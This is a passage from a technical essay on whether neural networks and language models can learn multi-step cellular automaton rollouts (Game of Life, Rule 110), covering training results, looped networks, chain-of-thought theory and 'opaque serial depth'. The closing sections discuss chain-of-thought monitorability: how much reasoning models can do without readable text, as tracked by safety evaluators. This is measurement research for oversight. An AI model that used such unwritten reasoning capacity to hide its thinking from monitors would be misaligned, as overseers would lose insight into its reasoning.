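|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0, 0, dead | 0, 0, dead |
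| 2 | 0, 0, dead | 0, 1, alive |
| 3 | 0, 1, alive | 0.1, 2, alive |
| 4 | 1, 2, dead | 1.1, 3, dead |

More than four neighbours give the same result as four. The term 0.1c makes the output exactly 1 instead of 2 for a live cell with three neighbours, so the next step can use the output as its input.

In a convolutional network, a and b are two 3 × 3 filters, sets of weights that the network applies at every position. A second layer combines them. Together the two layers have 23 weights, and t copies of this pair in a row compute t steps. Springer and Kenyon add a last layer that only pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, which brings the total to 2t + 1 layers and 23t + 2 weights. This is the smallest ordinary network with ReLU units that can do the task. It cannot skip steps, because only t of its layers take input from neighbouring cells, and each extends the network's receptive field by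 one cell in every direction.

### How often training found the weights

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks from random weights for each combination of rollout length and width they tested. Each network trained on a million random 32 × 32 boards and had to output the board t steps later, without being given the boards in between. A run counted as a success only if the network learned to predict every board perfectly.

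| Steps | Layers | Weights in the smallest network | Successes at that size | Filters per layer needed for success in over half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 | 3 of 64 | 3 times as many |
| 2 | 5 | 48 | none | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 7 | 71 | none | more than 24 times as many |
| 4 | 9 | 94 | none | more than 24 times as many |
| 5 | 11 | 117 | none | more than 24 times as many |

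The smallest networks already had enough layers, so extra width only made training more likely to succeed. Springer and Kenyon explain this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network learns because some small part of it happens to start with favourable weights. A rough calculation supports this explanation for one step. A network with three times as many filters has six that read neighbours, which form 15 pairs. If each pair were an independent attempt with a 3 in 64 chance, about 51% of such networks would succeed, although the pairs are not independent because they share filters.

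The lack of any success at two steps is weak evidence that the second step is harder to learn than the first. If a network had an independent 3 in 64 chance of learning each step, it would learn both about once in 450 runs, so 64 runs would usually produce no success. The wide networks are better evidence that longer rollouts are harder to learn. A three-step network with 24 times as many filters has about 25,000 weights instead of 71, yet fewer than half of these networks learned the task.

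Oddly, wide four-step networks succeeded more often than three-step ones. Springer and Kenyon suggest that this is noise, or that three, four and five steps may be about equally hard for these networks.

They also found that a nearly correct network can be a worse starting point for training than random weights that happen to lead to a solution. They took a one-step network that had learned the rule, flipped the sign of one randomly chosen weight and trained it again. About 90% of these runs failed. When they instead flipped one sign in the network's original random weights, only about 20% failed.

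The paper describes such sign flips as tiny changes, which is questionable in a network with 25 weights. In the formula above, changing −10a to +10a would keep overcrowded cells alive instead of killing them. Adding small random amounts to the solution's weights had little effect, so the solution is not an isolated point, but training does not reliably return to it from a larger error.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

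On a graph of success against the number of steps t, the smallest networks would appear too shallow to simulate more than one step, even though their depth grew with t. At a fixed depth, too, a drop in accuracy may mean only that training failed to find weights that solve the task.

A wider network's success does not show that the narrow one was deep enough, because a wide layer can perform several updates at once. To show that, we need weights that solve the task at the original depth and width, which Springer and Kenyon had.

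No such weights are known for the Rule 110 networks of Lee and colleagues, who limit their claims to a fixed training budget.

### The same weights at every step

The hand-set solution repeats the same 23 weights at every step, but Springer and Kenyon's networks had to learn them separately for each one. Bibin and Dereventsov compared the two arrangements in networks of the smallest size, with 100 runs per setting and a learning rate tuned for each optimiser. They also replaced the random training boards with a single 64 × 64 board that they designed to contain the most informative patterns in several orientations. These are the success rates with the common optimiser Adam and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the first ReLU:

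| Task | Weights to learn | Random boards | Designed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 23 | 89% | 96% |
| Two steps, shared weights | 23 | 44% | 81% |
| Two steps, separate weights | 46 | 15% | 68% |

Both two-step networks have the same depth, but the one with separate weights for each step did worse, despite having more weights. If it learned each step as reliably as a one-step network does, it would succeed in about 79% of runs on random boards (0.89²), but it succeeded in only 15%. One likely reason for the gap is that its first two layers receive an error signal only through the next two, which start out random. Sharing the weights helps because whatever the network learns about one step also applies to the other.

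No network learned three or more steps, whatever the optimiser, learning rate or starting weights. Bibin and Dereventsov suspect that the unpredictability of Life caused the failures. This seems doubtful, since three stacked copies of a trained one-step network would solve the three-step task perfectly and be the same size as the networks that failed.

Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, also required the same rule at every step but used a different method instead of gradient descent. It treats every unseen cell and every entry of the rule table as an unknown, and gives each cell its own copy of the rule. It then alternates between making each cell consistent with its inputs under its own copy and making all the copies agree. From a single pair of rows, five steps apart on a ring of 30 cells, it recovered Rule 110 and all the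 rows in between. Rule 30 took about a sixteenth of the time, and all 100 runs on that rule succeeded when the correction steps were small enough. The first and last rows can therefore contain enough information to determine the rule, even where gradient descent has trouble finding it. Elser did not apply the method to Life. With three inputs per cell there are only 256 possible rules, but the method also worked with six inputs, where there are about $10^{19}$.

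### A better-suited activation function

Changing the function inside each unit can make the smallest one-step network learn reliably. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, argue that ReLU suits the rule badly. Its output never falls as its input rises, whereas a cell in Life survives only if its number of neighbours is neither too low nor too high. A parabola rises and falls by itself. For example,

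$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \left(s + \tfrac{c}{2} - 3\right)^2$$

is positive for exactly those cells that will be alive at the next step.

In their experiments, the ReLU network failed in all 16 runs. When the square function replaced ReLU, with no added weights or layers, the network succeeded in 15 of 16. When it could also learn the coefficients of its parabolas, which raised the trainable parameters from 25 to 34 but added no layers, it succeeded in all 128 runs.

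Tanh failed in all 16 of Ahmed and Davis's runs, although it had succeeded in 89% of Bibin and Dereventsov's. The two setups differ in their output layers, training boards and learning rates, with Ahmed and Davis using 0.001 and the earlier study 0.03. Both sets of networks had to compute only one step of the game, so a depth limit could not explain the difference in results.

### Intermediate boards

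Training on the intermediate boards removes most of the difficulty. With a target after every step, a t-step network has t separate one-step problems, which wide networks solve easily. Guo and Liu trained an ordinary convolutional network to predict the next frame, and it completed every eight-step Life rollout in their test when run repeatedly on its own output.

Their diffusion models show how much this matters when the weights stay the same. They trained an eight-layer network to turn noise into the next eight frames of Life, given the previous eight. The network got 42.2% of rollouts entirely right when it refined all eight frames together over eight passes, and 99.9% when it completed one frame per pass and kept that frame fixed as input for the next.

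The joint method could work in principle, because if every pass applied the rule once to each frame, the correct part of the rollout would grow by one frame per pass. Guo and Liu found that training does not produce this behaviour. Using 49 passes instead of eight hardly improved the result, and increasing the layers from four to eight only moved the breakdown from the fourth frame to the fifth.

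With one frame at a time, the eight-layer network also handled two updates per frame, getting 99.1% of rollouts right, but it failed on most boards at four updates per frame. Eight layers are enough for four steps in the hand-set construction, so this failure, too, may be due to training, although a network that also has to remove noise may need some of its layers for that.

Looped networks can have a similar problem if training checks only their final output. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025) trained automata to solve grid puzzles, using a small neural network as the local rule. When training gave a target only for the final step, the intermediate states often became corrupted and had to recover, even in rollouts of just 15 steps. Targets at every step reduced the problem. Similarly, Burtsev's networks predicted two steps ahead more accurately when they also had to output the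 rows in between.

Such targets can be removed partway through training. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a curriculum for following links that first requires the network to reach the right node after each loop. Later training grades only the final answer, to test whether the network still takes one step per loop.

### Hundreds of layers and only the final board

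Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained looped transformers on Life without intermediate boards. The input was a random board of up to 17 × 17 cells and a number of steps, and the network had to output the final board. They compared three existing designs (HRM, TRM and URM) with their own and with a transformer without loops. The looped networks work in rounds, each of which sends the signal through the layers many times:

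| Network | Layers in sequence per round | Parameters | Boards entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 8 in total | not listed | 8.2% |
| HRM | 24 | 27 million | 5.0% |
| TRM | 42 | 7 million | 7.1% |
| URM | 42 | 7 million | 55.4% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 48 | 13.6 million | 66.1% |

TRM did no better than the network without loops, despite being much deeper. URM has the same depth as TRM and about as many parameters, but its accuracy was almost eight times as high. Unlike TRM, URM has a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and its training backpropagates the error through the loops differently.

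The new design limits how much each loop can change the network's internal state, but the size of the training batches mattered even more. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared two ways of training with the same architecture and depth. With 8,192 examples processed at once, accuracy on new boards and longer rollouts was 63.2%. With the same number processed in four smaller batches and the gradients added up, which normally makes little difference, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

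About a third of the boards remained unsolved, and more depth did not help. In one closely examined run, accuracy rose by about two percentage points over the first few rounds and then stayed flat up to round 24, when the signal had gone through 1,152 layers. Accuracy was also about the same for rollouts ten steps longer than those in training. The network does not appear to have run out of sequential steps, although boards this small often settle down, which could make the later steps easier to predict.

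The network may instead have trouble finding a cell's neighbours. It reads the grid as a single sequence of tokens, so the distance to the cell above depends on the width of the board, which varies. Guo and Liu found a related problem in a two-layer transformer that predicted Life one frame at a time. With position codes that followed the token sequence, it completed 39.1% of rollouts, and nearly all its errors were at the edges of the grid, where the distance to a neighbour changes. When the codes gave each cell's row and column separately, the same network completed every rollout.

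## Language models that write out or loop over the steps

A language model can get around the depth limit of a single pass by writing an intermediate result as text and reading it back. It can also feed the output vectors of a block of layers back into the same block. Both methods add depth without adding parameters.

### Written steps

A language model generates one token per pass through its layers. It adds each new token to its input, and the next pass starts again at the bottom layer. A model with L layers that writes m tokens before its answer can therefore send information through up to L × (m + 1) layers in sequence.

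The token linking one pass to the next carries little information. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it carries less than 16 bits, while the vector at the top of the network may have thousands of entries. This hardly matters for an automaton, because each cell is a single bit.

When a model writes out the rows of a 24-cell ring one cell at a time, each cell's old value is 24 tokens back, its left neighbour's is 25 back and its right neighbour's is 23 back. The exceptions are the first cell, whose left neighbour is one token back, and the last cell, whose right neighbour is 47 back. Attention fetches the three bits, and the feed-forward part applies the eight-row table. All three bits come from a finished row, so attention that runs only backwards is enough. In a single pass, by contrast, backward attention forces one position to do most of the computation.

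The model never needs a token more than 47 places back. The text grows by 24 tokens per update, but the memory the model needs stays at about 26 bits, just over one row. Writing out the steps also provides extra storage, but for this task the model needs only the extra depth.

### What the theorems prove

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token. Each token's position code specifies the gate's type and which earlier tokens hold its two inputs, so each pass only has to look up two bits and combine them.

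For Rule 110, the new value of a cell is (c XOR r) OR (c AND NOT l), which takes three gates if XOR counts as one. Writing out each gate would take three tokens per cell, compared with one token if the network applies the whole table at once.

The position codes in this proof contain the wiring of the circuit, so they differ for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal avoided this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). Their transformer has the same weights for all lengths and simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine writes and how its head moves. To find the symbol under the head, the network computes the head's position from the recorded moves and attends to the latest token that records a write at that position.

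A transformer that writes out a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P, and nothing beyond P, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time. The proof assumes numbers of about log n bits, attention that puts all its weight on the best matches, and a small change to the usual normalisation. Predicting Rule 110 is in P, so the result covers it for rows of any length, but the result does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

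Writing only a few tokens is not enough to take a model beyond TC0. If the model writes only c log₂ n bits, there are only $n^c$ possible texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have produced at that point.

Loops do better at this scale. About log n of them are enough to track any finite automaton, as described earlier, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that they are also enough to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. The number of written steps has to grow faster than log n for the same problems, under standard assumptions. The table compares these results with Rule 110:

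| What grows with the input | Permutations of five objects | Rule 110 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, unless TC0 = NC1 | No, unless P = NC |
| About log n written bits | No, unless TC0 = NC1 | No, unless P = NC |
| About log n loops | Yes | No, unless P = NC |
| One loop per step | Yes | Yes |
| One written token per input symbol or cell update | Yes | Yes |

### A block that performs one update

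A looped block that computes one update of the row computes t steps in t loops, like the repeated layer described earlier for Rule 110. But each loop adds its output to the vector it received, so if attention puts the neighbours l and r into two spare entries, the next loop adds the new neighbours' values to the old ones.

The block therefore has to clear its temporary values before it starts again, which Merrill and Sabharwal call memory management. For Rule 110 this takes only one more hidden unit. The four units

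$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(r), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c+r-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(l+c+r-2)$$

are enough to compute the new cell and to subtract l and r from their entries.

Small errors are more of a problem for a loop than for written text, because a written cell is exactly 0 or 1, whereas a loop passes on whatever numbers it computed. For the pattern 111 the formula reduces to 3 − l − c − r, so errors in the three cells can add up, and they may grow over 32 loops. A practical block would have to push each value back towards 0 or 1 on every loop.

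The network also has to stop at the right moment. If t is the same in every example, the program can fix the number of loops. If the question states t, either the program has to read it and set the number of loops, or the network needs a counter that freezes the row after t updates. A model that always makes four loops is still a fixed-depth model, so the theoretical limit disappears only if the number of loops can grow with the problem.

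### Thirty-two updates of 24 cells

To reach t = 32, a model that writes out every row produces 32 × 24 = 768 bits. A looped network with one update per loop needs 32 loops:

| | Writing every row | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Cell updates in total | 768 | 768 |
| Passes one after another | 768 | 32 |
| Form of the intermediate rows | Text | Vectors |
| Attention | Backwards is enough | Both directions, or a whole row in one vector |
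| Usual training | Every written bit is a target | An error signal goes back through all the loops |

Writing and looping take the same total work if they use the same block, because a written pass computes one new position and a loop computes 24. The cells within a row do not depend on one another, so a loop can compute them in parallel, but a model that writes them has to produce them in order. With enough parallel hardware, looping could be up to 24 times as fast.

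The model can write fewer bits in two ways. If the question is only about the first cell, the last dozen rows don't have to be complete, and 624 bits are enough. The model can also write only every second row, which takes 384 bits and a table of 32 entries, or every fourth row, which takes 192 bits and a table of 512 entries. A loop can skip steps in the same way.

Long written rollouts require very reliable updates. If each bit is 99.9% accurate and errors are independent, only 46% of the 768-bit texts would be error-free. To get 95% of them error-free, the model could make at most about one error per 15,000 bits.

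Written steps have a large advantage in training. If the training text contains the correct rows, a transformer can learn to predict all 768 bits in parallel, each from the correct row before it. A looped model is usually trained only on its final output, and the Game of Life networks often failed when trained that way.

Lee and colleagues used at most four passes before each erasure, far fewer than one per update, and their model never came close to solving t = 32.

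### Looped language models

Geiping and colleagues built one of the first large looped language models in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). The model has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, of which the middle four repeat. The number of loops varied at random during training and averaged 32, which amounts to 132 layers of computation.

Ouro, also from 2025, repeats its whole stack of layers and was trained with four loops. More open looped models followed in 2026, but *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that most of them are base models without strong reasoning abilities. The paper's researchers knew of no open family other than Ouro that reasons well and also lets the user change the number of loops.

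So far, running these language models for more loops than they trained with has improved their results little. In Geiping and colleagues' model, results on easy questions stop improving after a few loops, while results on school mathematics problems improve for longer before levelling off. Ouro does best at about four loops, the number it trained with, and gets worse with more.

The way these models are trained may explain this. The correct next word is the same whether the model runs 20 loops or 40, so a model trained with varying numbers of loops learns to reach an answer and hold it. An automaton's 33rd update has to change the row again, so a block that has learned to hold an answer will not continue the rollout just because it gets more loops.

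A block that has learned a repeatable step should work for more steps than it was trained on. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with adjustable depth used more computation at prediction time to solve hard problems that fixed-depth networks could not. For Rule 110, one could train a block to make t updates in t loops for every t up to 16, then run it for 32 loops. If the block computes the rule exactly and keeps its values close to 0 and 1, loops 17 to 32 only repeat the step it has already learned.

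### Friends who raise their hands

In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin and colleagues also tested large language models on a cellular automaton described as a game called Handsup. Friends sit around a table, and in each round every friend either raises a hand or doesn't, depending on what that friend and the nearest neighbours did in the round before. The model reads a description of several rounds, must infer the hidden rule, and then predicts the round one to four steps after the last one described. An answer counts as correct only if it is right for every friend.

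The game has two versions:

| | Simple game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 7 | 20 |
| Neighbours that matter on each side | 1 | 2 |
| Rounds shown | 5 | 10 |
| Possible rules | 256 | about 4.3 billion |
| Best result | 0.72 at one step, 0.69 at four | below 0.10 at every step |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the simple game. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, and allowing it up to 20,000 reasoning tokens improved its score only slightly over allowing none. Llama 3.3 70B and a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model did about as well as a trivial method that repeats the last round shown. In the harder game, only the Gemini models beat that method, and not by much.

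These models could write out their steps, so depth should not have been an obstacle. Four further rounds of the simple game contain 28 hand positions and four rounds of the harder game contain 80, both of which fit easily into a few hundred tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also hardly depend on the length of the rollout. They fell from 0.72 at one step to 0.69 at four, which means that each additional step succeeded about 98.6% of the time if the answer was right up to that point. Most errors were therefore already present at the first step, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was inferring the rule, not applying it repeatedly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because many of the 256 rules soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, after which predicting four steps ahead is little harder than predicting one.

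The scoring may also account for much of the loss. Rodkin and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to extract the final positions from each answer, and it extracted them correctly only about 80% of the time. They lowered the trivial method's score to account for this. If extraction errors are independent of whether the answer was right, and never turn a wrong answer into a right one, a model that always answered correctly would score only about 0.80. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 0.72 and 0.69 would then mean that about 90% and 86% of its answers were correct.

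Some games may not have a definite answer. Five rounds show the results of 28 three-friend patterns. If the patterns were random, about 18% of games would leave at least one of the rule's eight entries unseen. A perfect player who guessed the missing entries would be right about 94% of the time at one step and 91% at four. Extraction errors would lower those scores to about 0.75 and 0.73, only slightly above Gemini's. This estimate is rough because real rounds are not random, but missing entries and extraction errors may explain most of Gemini's failures on the simple game.

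The models really do fail at the harder game, but rollout is not the cause, because they already fail at one step. Missing information is not the main cause either, since ten rounds with 20 friends contain exactly as much evidence as the ten rows from which a small four-layer transformer predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time. However, that transformer had trained only on this task, while the large models had to infer a 32-entry rule from a description in words. Extraction might also have been less reliable for 20 friends than for seven, but that alone could hardly reduce a good score to below 0.10.

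Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so these scores do not show what current models can do. To test rollout specifically, one would state the rule in the prompt, choose rules and starting rows whose patterns keep changing, and go well beyond four steps. The model should also have no way to run code, because a few lines of code can solve the whole task.

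### How deep a single pass is

If a language model cannot write anything down, its depth again limits the number of sequential steps. Counting layers measures this limit only crudely, because architectures differ in what a layer contains. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore breaks a network down into operations on at most two numbers. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of these operations that is not interrupted by readable text.

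Their definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so they calculate an upper bound from the network's own operations. Multiplying two numbers and applying ReLU each count as one operation. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up), because each round can add the numbers in pairs.

In their worked example, a small network has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

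| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | One multiplication, one ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | One multiplication, two rounds of addition, one ReLU | 4 |
| Output | One multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds on depth from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model, because each of the longer sums needs one more round of addition.

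These thousands of operations do not amount to thousands of automaton updates. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, so each accounts for about 190 operations, most of them in long sums. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

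$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

For a plain transformer with four layers, vectors of 256 numbers and 24 tokens, this comes to 216. One update of a Rule 110 cell has a depth of 2, so 32 updates have a depth of at most 64. By this measure, four layers are more than deep enough for 32 steps. But a network cannot freely use the rounds of one long sum for separate updates, so the measure is only an upper limit on sequential work, and the number of updates a network can make may be far lower.

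A model that writes 768 bits has about the same opaque depth as one that writes nothing, because readable text interrupts the chain after every token. Looping, by contrast, multiplies the depth of the block by the number of loops. Models such as COCONUT, which feed their last vector back in as the next input instead of a token, also gain one full pass of opaque depth per step. That vector can carry far more than the 16 bits of a token.

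### How much depth current models have

Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that exceeded a depth of 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have mostly added sequential computation by letting models write more.

Kimi K3 is a recent exception to the slow growth. It has Gated DeltaNet layers, the type used in the Rule 110 experiment, and much more depth per layer than standard transformers. This fits the theory, because each round of the pairwise matrix multiplication described earlier contains its own sums.

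Figures from different studies are hard to compare. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens. That is above the maximum that Sheffield and colleagues give, but the figure comes from an automatic analyser and a slightly different definition. For DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole passage of text over many steps, the bound is 23,571 if the intermediate versions count as readable and 608,016 if they don't, although the network performs the same operations in both cases.

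OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be deeper than its predecessors. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions press reports that it is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were.

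### What they manage without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do with this depth. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several such properties in models before their release, including whether they could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less.

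That is nearly a sevenfold increase, while depth probably increased threefold at most. The two need not grow in proportion, because minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how many sequential steps it requires. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach that the model recognises immediately. Where steps can be combined in pairs, as in link-following, a few more layers can also cover many more steps.

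Better training also contributes. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps if their base model has lower perplexity (predicts text better), and that some architecture changes also helped. draganover collects further evidence for a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written steps. Lower perplexity does not by itself add layers, so part of the improvement may come from weights that make better use of a model's existing depth. But larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers, so the correlation alone does not separate the effect of better weights from that of added depth.

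None of these results gives the number of Rule 110 updates that a current model can make in one pass. At one update per layer, a 62-layer model would have room for about 60 updates of a 24-cell ring after using a layer or two to collect the bits. That would be enough for t = 32 without writing anything or looping. But predicting ordinary text rarely requires this computation, so a model may not have learned it, and success at mathematics without written steps does not show that it has. The most direct measurement would be to give a model the rule and the starting row, forbid written steps, and increase t until its answers are no better than chance.
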